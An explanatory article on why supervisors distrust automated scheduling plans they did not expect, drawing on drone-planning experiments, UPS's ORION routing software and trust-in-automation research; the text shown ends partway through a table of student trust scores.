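# Why People Distrust Automated Scheduling Decisions They Did Not Expect, and How Schedulers Can Show Their Reasons

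## Automated schedulers and the people who supervise them

An automated scheduler is software that decides which person, vehicle or machine does which task, and when. Hospitals use schedulers to draw up nurses' rosters, airlines use them to assign crews, and armed forces use them to divide a search area among drones. A human supervisor (called an "operator" in many studies) usually oversees the plan and may accept, change or reject it. Supervisors often judge plans by standards that nobody wrote into the software. When those standards conflict with the software's own measure, the supervisor may come to distrust the scheduler, even if its plans score better than any the supervisor would have made by hand.

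### What a scheduler takes in and puts out

A scheduler works from a list of tasks, a list of the people or machines that could do them, a set of constraints and an objective. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For example, a van cannot carry more than its load limit, and a nurse cannot work on two wards at once. The objective is the quantity the scheduler tries to maximize or minimize, such as the area a team of drones covers or the cost of a day's deliveries. The scheduler produces a timetable showing who or what will do each task. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, adds that a scheduler for vehicles has to estimate how long each one will take to reach its next task, so the timetable depends on the routes.

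Most objectives mix several aims that pull against each other, and the common way to mix them is a weighted sum:

$$J(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x)$$

Here $x$ is a complete plan, each $f_i(x)$ measures one feature of it, such as kilometres driven, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts relative to the others. The scheduler looks for the plan with the best $J$ among those that meet every constraint.

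Suppose a delivery depot's scheduler minimises kilometres driven, plus twice the minutes of lateness, plus half the minutes of overtime. Here are two possible plans for tomorrow, with a last column for the case where lateness counts four times instead of twice:

| | Kilometres | Minutes late | Minutes of overtime | Score, lateness weight 2 | Score, lateness weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80 | 0 | 60 | 110 | 110 |
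| Plan B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The scheduler picks the plan with the lower score, which is plan B with the first set of weights and plan A with the second, even though the vans, roads and customers are the same. A weight of 2 means that the scheduler will accept another minute of lateness whenever that saves more than two kilometres. Somebody had to choose that weight, and a dispatcher who looks only at the finished timetable can't see it.

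Designers usually choose a scheduler's objective well before anyone uses the software. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, point out that planning software for unmanned vehicles typically has an objective with fixed weights, covering only the variables its designers thought of in advance. The software can then seem opaque to the person using it, and it is brittle, meaning that it copes badly when priorities change mid-mission. Factories have the same problem. *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026), which deals with preventive maintenance, starts from the concern that a mathematically optimal timetable may not suit the expert who has to run it.

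### Why the plan is rarely the best one possible

The number of possible plans grows very quickly as tasks are added. There are $5^{20}$ ways, about 95 trillion, to divide twenty tasks among five vehicles, and roughly $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ if the order of each vehicle's tasks matters. Many scheduling problems, including the assignment of mixed teams of vehicles to tasks that Clare studied, are NP-hard. No known method always finds the best answer to such problems without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

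So most schedulers search approximately. A simple version starts from any plan that meets the constraints, makes a small change (moving one task to another van or swapping two tasks), keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until time runs out. This method can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would score better. Simulated annealing, a well-known refinement, accepts some changes that worsen the score early on to escape such dead ends. Other methods combine parts of good plans into new ones, or assign tasks through a simulated auction among the vehicles. Some of these methods involve chance, so they can produce different plans from identical inputs.

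Exact optimisation is sometimes feasible, but it may not be worth the wait. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compared an exact optimiser with a much simpler forecasting method for deciding when to admit robots that will need help from staff. The optimiser took 205 milliseconds per decision with two robots and 1.2 seconds with eight, while the simple method took about one millisecond. The extra computing brought no detectable improvement in which robots the system selected. (The two methods admitted different numbers of robots, so the comparison is indirect.)

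The plan on the screen is usually good but seldom provably the best, so a supervisor who thinks they see an improvement may be right.

Everyday events can make even a perfect plan outdated. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025) gives the examples of a worker calling in sick and a job overrunning and creating a backlog. In Clare's drone missions, targets move and new tasks appear while the vehicles are in the air, so the scheduler has to produce a new plan within seconds. Airlines also have to replan, though less quickly, whenever a storm or a broken aircraft disrupts the day's timetable, and software firms now sell AI for this work. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company's new AI agents will begin with crew scheduling and disruption management. Because of constant replanning, the supervisor has to judge one plan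 after another, each slightly different from the last.

### The supervisor's job

Supervisors' authority varies considerably. In the arrangement Clare describes, one person oversees several unmanned vehicles, acting more as a mission manager than a pilot. The supervisor sets high-level goals, such as where to search, and approves or adjusts the plans, but cannot steer or task a single vehicle directly. The scheduler cannot change the overall plan without the supervisor's approval. Meanwhile, the supervisor must also identify targets in camera images and authorise any use of weapons.

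Office managers have more discretion. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), on staff in financial services, presents the software's allocation as a starting point for the manager, who makes the final decision. The manager might know that one task is more urgent than the system's records indicate, or that a certain analyst cannot take a certain job for reasons missing from the data. Changing or rejecting an automated decision in this way is called an override.

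Overriding an automated schedule is hard because its parts depend on each other. If a supervisor moves one engineer to an urgent repair, somebody else has to cover that engineer's afternoon, which may push a third person into overtime. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* observes that coordinators make these changes by hand, in real time, and may not realise how a change affects the rest of the schedule. Workload adds to the difficulty. A supervisor with too much to do has no attention left to check whether a plan needs adjusting, as Clare notes, and one with too little to do gets bored and tired, which also hurts performance.

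The supervisor often carries the responsibility too. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) saw human oversight of the software as a professional and ethical necessity because shift work is socially complicated, not because they distrusted the software. In an older laboratory experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust was a stronger predictor of handing over control when participants knew the partner was a machine. The experimenters suggested that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that it stays with them when the partner is a machine. This is only one possible reading of the result, but it fits what the nurse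 planners said.

To do any of this, a supervisor needs a mental model of the situation and of how the scheduler makes its decisions. Clare distinguishes the real world, the engineers' model of it in the software, and the supervisor's own model, and notes that any two may differ. The supervisor may have heard about a closed road that is missing from the software's map, or may not know that a vehicle is low on fuel. Either gap makes the plan look odd to the supervisor.

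### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Nobody can check every plan from first principles, least of all every few seconds, so supervisors use trust in place of a full check. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most of this field uses that definition, and Clare adopts it for schedulers. The goals in the definition are the supervisor's, so a scheduler that optimizes its objective flawlessly can still deserve little trust if that objective is the wrong one. Trust, as an attitude, also differs from reliance, which is whether the supervisor actually follows the scheduler's plan.

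Trust in a scheduler and reliance on it can easily differ. A supervisor may trust the scheduler but not use it because setting it up takes too long, or may doubt a plan but approve it because three alarms are going off. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See report that people tend to choose manual control when they trust themselves a lot and the machine only a little, and automation when they doubt themselves. An experiment that counts overrides therefore measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust needs further evidence.

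Lee and See divide the possible grounds for trusting a scheduler into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, such as whether last month's rosters worked and whether the vans arrived on time. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its method suits the present situation. A supervisor who understands the depot's weighted sum, and agrees that one minute should count as much as two kilometres, has grounds for trust based on process. Purpose is why the designers built the software, and whether the organisation is using it for the job they intended.

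A supervisor may trust a scheduler because of its record, its method or its designers' aim, and may infer one of these from another. For example, a supervisor may infer from a run of good plans that the method is sensible, or use the designers' stated aim to predict how the software will behave before it has any record. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the person observes, and that trust based on only one of these grounds is fragile. If they are right, a supervisor who knows only that the scheduler has done well so far has little other reason to trust it when it produces a strange plan. Much of the research they review concerns autopilots, pumps, navigation aids and warning signals, so applying their argument to schedulers is partly an extrapolation.

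Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the scheduler performs in the case at hand, so more trust is not always better. A scheduler might make good plans on nine days out of ten and bad ones whenever a road closes. A supervisor who always trusts it at ninety per cent is right on average but will still send vans to the closed road. Lee and See describe such trust as lacking temporal specificity, because it reflects the scheduler's long-run record but not changes from one moment to the next.

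People can trust automation too much or too little. As an example of too little trust, Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field research in paper mills, where some operators rejected the new automated controllers and so lost some of their potential benefit. Zuboff also quoted an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy at being cut off from those signs. Clare reports that supervisors with low trust in an automated scheduler may spend too much time replanning or adjusting the schedule.

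The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the standard example of people trusting automation too much. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. People can also trust automated schedulers too much. One participant in the nurse-scheduling study spoke of trusting the system unconditionally, and Clare found in the MIT experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles that frequent video game players were especially prone to overtrust.

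Both of those stories have a clear moral because we know which side was right. A supervisor looking at an unexpected plan does not know that yet. Lee and See, citing earlier work by Rasmussen and colleagues, remark that a mismatch between what a person expects and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. In the depot example, the dispatcher sees that plan B makes one customer's delivery ten minutes late, although a plan with no late deliveries was available. Plan B is better by the scheduler's measure, 100 against 110, but it looks like a mistake to the dispatcher, who must approve it. It might be one, if the dispatcher knows that this customer will cancel the contract over a late delivery. Or the dispatcher may have forgotten what an hour of overtime costs. The timetable alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart, so the problem is what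 else the software could show, or let the dispatcher change, to make that possible.

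## Why a plan with a better score can look wrong

Two drones and two sites are enough to produce a plan that looks like a mistake but has the better score. Each drone must visit one site, and the flying times in minutes are:

| | To site 1 | To site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 6 | 14 |

A supervisor who starts with site 1 sees that drone A is nearest and expects it to go there. Drone B then has to take site 2, and the total flying time is 4 + 14 = 18 minutes. The scheduler minimizes total flying time, so it sends B to site 1 and A to site 2, which takes 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. On the map, the scheduler seems to have passed over the nearest drone for no reason.

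The scheduler's plan is better because drone A is 9 minutes faster than B at site 2 but only 2 minutes faster at site 1. Sending A to site 1 therefore gains 2 minutes and loses 9, which explains the 7-minute gap between the plans. Either plan is consistent with the rule "send the nearest drone", because A is nearest to both sites. A supervisor who considered site 2 first would have sent A there, as the scheduler did.

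All this assumes that total flying time is what matters and that the times in the table are right, but in real disagreements either assumption can fail. The supervisor may weigh the goals differently, or one side may have information that the other lacks. The scheduler may be planning further ahead, or across more of the fleet, than the supervisor. Frequent replanning may make a series of sensible plans look erratic. Or the plan may really be poor, because the search is approximate or the objective omits something. Several of these can be true at once.

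### Different goals and different weights

Suppose site 1 has survivors waiting and site 2 is a routine inspection. If a minute's delay at site 1 counts $w$ times as much as a minute's delay at site 2, the supervisor's plan scores $4w + 14$ and the scheduler's scores $6w + 5$. The supervisor's plan has the lower score, and so is better, when

$$4w + 14 < 6w + 5, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 4.5.$$

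A supervisor is right to want drone A at site 1 if they think a minute there matters five times as much, but should accept the scheduler's plan if they think it matters only three times as much.

Few supervisors could say whether their own number is three or five. Clare and colleagues describe a study by Hanson and colleagues of people working with an algorithm that scheduled several drones. The operators thought more in terms of overall goals and tactical objectives than numerical optimisation, and wanted to know why the algorithm recommended what it did. A goal such as "keep watch on the harbour" doesn't specify how many minutes of delay elsewhere it justifies. Somebody has to turn the goal into a weight, and that weight may not reflect what the supervisor meant.

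A weighted sum may also be wrong because it penalizes every minute of lateness equally, whereas a dispatcher may hardly mind five minutes but regard forty as a disaster. Howe and colleagues ran into this problem with a scheduler they built for the US Air Force's satellite control network. Clare and colleagues report that Howe's team argued that no formula written in advance could easily express everything a person wants from a schedule, partly because people's evaluations are probably non-linear and partly because the algorithm lacks some of the information.

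Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, describes a mission-planning experiment by Forest and colleagues in which participants' goals came to differ from the official ones. Six participants planned a mission for several drones, with targets of known value and risk. The algorithm could score plans on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. The instructions encouraged participants to aim for high target value and a short mission. Some versions of the software had sliders for changing the weights, but a version without sliders produced the best plans as measured by target value and time alone. Participants said afterwards that they had set their own limits on risk and had considered more than the two stated criteria. They also gave their highest ratings to the version that offered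 the most control, and trusted its solutions more.

Six people are too few to establish which version produces better plans. Their explanations matter more, because they show how a plan can score lower without anyone making a mistake. The participants had accepted a lower value or a longer mission in return for less risk, but the experimenters' measure did not count the reduction in risk.

Setting the weights openly doesn't always settle disputes about a plan. In Clare's experiment, 20 participants could choose which goals the planner should count. Three said it seemed to favour some goals over others, although the chosen goals had equal weights. Clare suspected a flaw in the planner's performance or design. Alternatively, the equal weights may not have given the goals equal influence. If one plan covers far more ground than another but both burn nearly the same fuel, ground covered will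 decide the choice even if the two goals have equal weights.

### Facts that only one side has

Suppose the supervisor has just heard about a storm between drone B and site 1, and flying around it adds 20 minutes. The scheduler's plan now takes 26 + 5 = 31 minutes, while the supervisor's still takes 18. Any detour longer than 7 minutes would reverse the ranking. A scheduler without the weather report will still show a total of 11 minutes for its plan.

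The delivery company UPS had this trouble with ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), the software that sets the order of stops for its 55,000 American van drivers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) gives the company's account. Some customers were in the wrong place on the maps, and some travel times and distances were very inaccurate. UPS eventually bought a commercial map database and corrected it with GPS data from its vans and the drivers' handheld computers. The engineers first estimated that preparing a single driver's route for ORION would take 17 working days, much of it correcting maps, and later reduced this to six.

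Sometimes a plan looks wrong because it accounts for something the supervisor has missed. In Clare's experiment, 53 per cent of the participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choice. Clare suggests that the planner may have been taking into account things they had not understood, such as a vehicle's speed or its need to refuel soon. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) explains how the same planner handles fuel. Every vehicle must return to base before it runs out, and it may return early if that lets it finish more tasks on time. The software manages this automatically to reduce the supervisor's workload, but a supervisor who never has to think about fuel may be puzzled when a drone with half its fuel left turns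 away from a target.

### Looking further ahead, or across the whole fleet

In the two-drone example, the supervisor settles site 1 before thinking about site 2. A UPS driver can't weigh every stop against all the others either, because a typical route has 140 to 160 stops. Machine Learning Times reported an example from Jack Levis, who directed process management at UPS. An optimised route may skip the house across the street because doing so saves a mile later in the day, but this looks absurd to a driver who is already parked there.

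Holland and colleagues compare a driver's chosen route with ORION's route for the same stops. The driver visited two neighbourhoods twice each. ORION's route visited each of them once, took a more efficient way through a third, and was 30 miles shorter. Even experts can be slow to see such savings. In October 2007, the team demonstrated the software to UPS's vice president for industrial engineering by driving one of its routes. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had spent years "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing".

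To persuade other managers, UPS built a game in which players put a day's stops in order by hand. After each choice, the computer worked out the best way to finish the route and showed the total cost. A player who chose the house next door because it seemed the obvious next stop could see how that choice affected the day's total cost, and undo it.

The drone planner that Cummings and colleagues describe has the same problem across a whole fleet. Each drone plans several tasks ahead, and its bid for a new task is the amount that task would add to its plan's score. The highest bidder gets the task, so a nearby drone with a full schedule can lose it to a distant one with little else to do. The drones may also swap tasks later. To understand why a particular drone got a task, a supervisor would need to know what all the others were doing.

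### Plans that keep changing

If drone B needed 7 minutes to reach site 2 instead of 14, both plans in the example would take 11 minutes. A light headwind on one route would then make one plan slightly faster, and the advantage would shift back when the wind dropped. A scheduler that always displayed the best plan would swap the two drones each time to save a few seconds. Each plan would be defensible, but a supervisor watching the changes would probably conclude that the software could not settle on a plan.

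One way to reduce this is to ignore small gains. The software in Clare and colleagues' experiment prompted the supervisor to replan only when a new plan scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one.

At UPS, routes changed from day to day because each morning's packages made a different route the cheapest. Before ORION, drivers had roughly followed a "base route" that company engineers had drawn up through all the streets in their area. Because the route was regular, drivers knew, for example, how to avoid a school when the children came out, and loaders could put packages in the van in roughly the order of delivery. ORION's first routes followed no consistent pattern and took no account of how the van was loaded, so drivers needed longer to find each package. Drivers therefore preferred a familiar route partly because it was faster.

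UPS responded by putting familiarity into the objective. Engineers used past deliveries to work out a normal range for each customer's place in the route, say between third and tenth. In simplified form, the new objective was

$$\text{cost} = \text{travel} + \text{waiting} + \text{lateness} + \sum_i \left( c_i^{-} e_i + c_i^{+} l_i \right)$$

where $e_i$ is the number of places by which customer $i$ comes too early in the route, $l_i$ is the number of places by which the customer comes too late, and $c_i^{-}$ and $c_i^{+}$ are the penalties per place. If the driver serves this customer twelfth, the route incurs two late penalties. The software will still do that if it saves enough elsewhere. Local planners can adjust the ranges, for example before Christmas, when a heavily loaded van may have to keep close to the base route.

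*Meet ORION* (2014), a bulletin from TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters, the drivers' union, gave a different account, warning members that they might never run their route the same way twice. It appeared more than six years after the 2007 demonstration, so the penalties evidently hadn't made the routes feel regular to everyone. Both accounts may be accurate, because a customer who moves between third and tenth place stays within the range and adds no penalty. ORION may have since become less predictable for drivers, because UPS has added a feature that, according to Business Review, recalculates routes throughout the day as traffic, pickups and orders change.

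### Plans that really are poor

Approximate search can miss obvious improvements. The drone planner chooses search paths only four waypoints ahead because computing time grows exponentially with path length. Drones can therefore keep searching nearby ground while a distant area goes unsearched. Cummings and colleagues call this behaviour myopic and expect the human supervisor, who can see further ahead, to correct it by creating search tasks in remote areas. Holland and colleagues, UPS's engineers, write that the company's ORION system also misses many things "that a human would easily notice" and that some drivers can do better.

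A plan can also be poor because its objective left something out. ORION's first version was designed to find low-cost routes that met every promised delivery time, and it saved money in laboratory tests. The team then spent several months following its routes in a car and concluded that drivers could not use them. The software ignored how the vans were loaded, and it scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from them. It also allowed zigzagging across busy streets, which UPS trains its drivers to avoid because it is dangerous. UPS halted the tests and gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or drop it. The revised version penalized left turns and zigzags where they would be unsafe.

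Omitting a goal is, in effect, giving it a weight of zero, so there is no sharp line between a poor plan and a disagreement over weights. In the UPS case, though, the company agreed with its drivers about these goals once somebody had spelled them out. That took a long time. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. Everyone on the project wanted consistency, but nobody could define it, and the arguments stopped work. The team resumed by building routes by hand, spending months on a single driver's route before adding others. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, describe the same obstacle more generally, reporting that scheduling experts often have difficulty describing how they make their decisions. This makes it hard for designers to include all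 the criteria that experts use.

Other complaints were about plain errors. TDU reported that ORION had sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets, because the next stop was closest in raw mileage, and had told them to deliver to both sides of divided roads that they couldn't cross. The group expected UPS to fix some of these faults, but thought the software would never account for weather, closed roads or a bulky load that the driver must deliver early to make room to move in the van.

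It is hard to judge how widespread the discontent was. Holland and colleagues, who built the system, say that a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked ORION and that others welcomed it for making their work simpler, but they give no survey figures. TDU was campaigning against what it saw as the use of technology to harass drivers, and doesn't say how many drivers had complained. The two sides also describe drivers' freedom differently. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* noted that UPS still encouraged drivers to use their own judgement, whereas TDU said that managers wanted drivers to follow ORION's order 85 per cent of the time and called in those who fell short. A driver who knew a route was wrong could depart from it, but might have to explain why.

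### Telling the causes apart

These causes look much alike to a supervisor. In the experiment reported in both Clare's thesis and Clare and colleagues' 2012 article, some of the 30 participants wrote down what had frustrated them. One thought the planner was fast but did not produce an optimal plan. Another did not understand why it left tasks unassigned while "some vehicles were seemingly idle". A third complained of "obviously poor decisions", felt that much of the decision-making was hidden, and added, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." In an earlier experiment with a version of the same system, about 35 per cent of participants found the planner frustrating, and one wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

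Clare and colleagues conclude that participants' trust fell when a plan did not seem logical to them, however good the plan really was. That is plausible, but it rests on remarks like these. The questionnaires had no scale for trust, and satisfaction with the plans did not differ significantly between groups with different degrees of control over the objective.

The complaint about idle vehicles shows how little a supervisor can infer from the screen. A drone with time to spare before its next task may be circling near its last one because it was set to do so before the mission. It may be short of fuel, or it may be reserved for something more valuable. The weights given to different goals may also be the cause. The participant who complained could give high priority to only one goal at a time, and when that goal was covering ground, the drones did not carry out any search tasks the supervisor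 had created. The planner may also have missed a better plan.

The researchers also had trouble telling whether a plan was poor or only looked poor. Clare's 2010 thesis says that participants were frustrated by "sub-optimal automation performance". The 2012 article, discussing the same remarks, changes this to "perceived suboptimal" performance and calls the algorithm's solutions optimised. The article doesn't compare the plans that annoyed people with the best plans available, so readers can't tell which wording is right.

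Each cause needs a different remedy. A supervisor who weighs the goals differently needs a way to change the weights, and explaining the existing weights will only confirm the disagreement. If the supervisor or the scheduler lacks a fact, that fact has to be supplied. When the scheduler has looked further ahead, it may be enough to show the problems the expected plan would cause later. If plans are erratic, the scheduler should make fewer changes or penalize unfamiliar plans. A poor plan should be overridden and the scheduler then improved, because a persuasive explanation would do harm.

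Overruling the scheduler and sending drone A to site 1 wastes 7 minutes if the original flying times hold, but accepting the scheduler's plan wastes 13 minutes if the storm is in the way. If the software's data doesn't include the storm, the supervisor sees the same plan and the same 11-minute total in both cases.

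## How unmet expectations lower trust

A supervisor can lose trust in a scheduler when a plan turns out worse than the supervisor hoped, or when it looks wrong before anyone has carried it out. Researchers know more about the first case, partly because results are easier to measure than surprise. Clare built a simulation of one person overseeing a team of drones, in which trust depends on the gap between the performance the supervisor expects and what the supervisor sees.

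### How the simulation works

The drones search an area divided into 4,150 cells, and their performance is the number of new cells they cover per second. The simulated supervisor notices changes in this rate after a delay of about 150 seconds, which Clare builds from three shorter delays in a row. If the rate suddenly dropped, the supervisor would register about 2 per cent of the drop after 30 seconds and 58 per cent after 150 seconds, so brief fluctuations have little effect on the rate the supervisor perceives.

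Expected performance, $E$, starts at a level that reflects training and experience. It then drifts towards perceived performance, $P$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{P - E}{190}$$

Time is in seconds, so a larger number under the line would mean slower drift. The gap, $G$, is the shortfall as a fraction of what the supervisor expected:

$$G = \frac{E - P}{E}$$

This gap determines how capable the scheduler seems to the supervisor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

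$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{12(G - 0.13)}}$$

The formula is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Perceived capability, $C$, is 0.83 when the scheduler exactly meets expectations, 0.5 when it falls 13 per cent short and 0.12 when it falls 30 per cent short. The curve is steepest at 13 per cent, so a little extra disappointment does the most harm there. Finally, trust, $T$, moves towards perceived capability with a long delay:

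$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{410}$$

Suppose the supervisor expects 3.6 cells per second but perceives 2.9. (In Clare's data, 3.6 was the average search speed of supervisor and planner together, and 2.9 was the planner's speed alone.) The gap is 0.7/3.6, or about 19 per cent, which gives

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{12(0.194 - 0.13)}} \approx 0.32.$$

Trust starts at 0.88 in the simulation, so it begins to fall by (0.88 − 0.32)/410, or 0.0014, per second. That would be about 8 percentage points in a minute if nothing else changed. But the supervisor's expectations are falling too. If perceived performance stays at 2.9, the equations give:

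| Minutes | Expected performance | Gap | Perceived capability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 19% | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 15% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Trust reaches its lowest point after about five minutes and then starts to recover. The drones are searching no faster than before, but the supervisor has got used to them. If real people behave like this, rising trust is poor evidence that a scheduler has improved, and someone who expects little may trust a bad scheduler more than an expert trusts a good one. Clare acknowledges that a supervisor with very low expectations could end up with higher trust.

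In a full mission the gap tends to reopen, because the drones have less and less new ground to cover. Once they have searched half the area, they cover new cells at half the original rate, even if they fly just as well. The simulated supervisor's expectations lag behind this decline, so trust falls even though the scheduler has made no error. The equations leave out the ground already covered, which a real supervisor might take into account.

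Clare estimated several of these numbers, including the starting level of trust and the 410-second delay, by fitting the simulation to 60 missions from the earlier experiment with 30 participants. Trust ratings were missing, so Clare used participants' satisfaction with the plans instead. When Clare fitted each mission separately, the best value for the trust delay ranged from 1 second to 1,200 seconds, the length of a mission, so the data evidently constrain it very little.

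On average, the fitted simulation accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in area covered during a mission, but only 16 to 34 per cent of the variation in workload and the two kinds of intervention it modelled. Interventions are better evidence about trust than area covered, because area covered follows much the same curve in every mission. Clare matched the area covered equally closely in a mission where the supervisor accepted every plan, using a version of the simulation that left out trust.

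### Where the trust equation comes from

Clare adapted the idea that trust follows perceived capability with a delay from a model that Gao and Lee (2006) set out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Their simulated person runs a pasteurisation plant and can switch between automatic and manual control. At each step $n$, the person updates a belief, $B$, about how capable the automation is, and trust moves towards that belief:

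$$T_n = (1 - s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is a random fluctuation, and $s$ sets how fast trust changes. Gao and Lee used $s = 0.5$, so trust moves halfway to the new belief at each step. The person also has self-confidence, a similar running estimate of their own ability to run the plant by hand, and switches modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. This threshold lets the model reproduce how people in the real data tended to spend a whole trial in one mode or the other.

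Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people who had run the simulated plant while faults of increasing size affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Across conditions, the correlation between simulated and reported trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in how much people used the automation. However, they had chosen some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so they still needed to test it on new data.

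Gao and Lee's trust equation, unlike Clare's, does not include expected performance. A supervisor with a mediocre but consistent scheduler would have middling trust in it under Gao and Lee's model, but high trust under Clare's after getting used to it. Gao and Lee's model is closer to calibrated trust, though Clare's seems to better describe someone whose new scheduler performs worse than their training led them to expect.

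Gao and Lee also consider what people can learn about automation while they aren't using it. Some automation stays visible, like a radar display that air traffic controllers can watch even when they ignore its advice. With other automation, people can see how well it works only when someone switches it on. In Gao and Lee's simulations, people returned to visible automation sooner after a fault had ended, because they could see that it was working again. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but did not recover fully in another.

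A supervisor who rejects a scheduler's plan never sees how it would have turned out, so if a good but unexpected plan lowers the supervisor's trust, that trust may have no chance to recover.

### Trying to change people's expectations

To test the simulation's predictions, Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at MIT. Each flew two 20-minute missions with four simulated vehicles. Before starting, one group read six favourable comments about the planner from people who had used it in an earlier experiment, a second group read six complaints, and a third read nothing. Every two minutes during the missions, participants rated how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the planner. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) also reports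 the experiment.

People who read favourable comments rated their trust during the missions 15 per cent higher than people who read nothing, and 24 per cent higher than people who read complaints. Reading complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing. A 12-question survey at the end of the experiment found no significant difference in trust between the groups, which suggests that experience with the planner had outweighed what people had read about it.

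Clare had predicted that the complaints would improve results, because less trusting supervisors would guide the imperfect planner more often. The simulation predicted that the area covered would be 68.6 per cent after complaints and 60.3 per cent after favourable comments. The experiment showed no detectable difference (p = 0.98, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). But the group that read complaints flew 11 of the 14 missions in which somebody destroyed a target by mistake.

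The results fit the prediction better among the 18 participants who often played video games. Gamers who had read complaints covered 66.0 per cent of the area, against 59.6 per cent for gamers who had read favourable comments. In the thesis's abstract, Clare reports this as a 10 per cent improvement. But it compares five people with six, it falls short of conventional significance (p = 0.086), and Clare decided to analyse gamers separately after seeing other results. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is only weak evidence for the prediction.

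Clare also tried to change expectations directly. Participants could see a graph of the area they had covered, next to a red line that they believed showed the average of previous users. For half the participants, the line ended at 53 per cent, which was really the average of the low performers in an earlier experiment. For the other half, it ended at 77 per cent, the average of the high performers. According to the simulation, the high line should have raised expectations, widened the gap, lowered trust and led people to intervene more.

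Instead, people who saw the high line reported lower expectations than those who saw the low one, and also thought the system was performing worse. The gap between expected and perceived performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did trust. Among people who saw the high line, 79 per cent wrote about feeling pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw the low one. One participant had given up looking at the graph.

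Clare blames the frustration of chasing an unreachable target. The wording of the question may have contributed too, because "expect" can mean a forecast or a standard. A supervisor far behind the red line may forecast poor performance but still believe the system ought to do better. In Clare's equations, trust depends on the standard, but participants may have reported their forecasts. If so, the experiment did not really test whether raising someone's standard lowers their trust.

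The ratings moved in the direction the simulation predicts. On average, the gap between expected and perceived performance widened to about 10 per cent over a mission while trust declined. Clare acknowledges that this alone can't show that the gap caused the decline, since anything else that built up during a mission, such as annoyance with odd plans, could have had the same effect. When asked afterwards, 42 per cent of people said their trust had fallen, 17 per cent said it had risen, and 21 per cent said both.

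### Grades lower than students expected

Better evidence that disappointment is linked to lower trust comes from *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), a study of 103 students in an online course. Students marked each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for harsh, lenient or careless markers. Each student had also marked their own essay, which gave a measure of the grade they expected. Kizilcec counted expectations as violated if a student's own mark was more than two points above the final grade.

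Each student received one of three explanations at random. The briefest said only that the grade came from their peers. A fuller one described how the algorithm corrected for bias and inaccuracy in the marking. The most detailed version added the individual marks and showed how the algorithm had adjusted them. Students then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6:

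| Explanation | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus the individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

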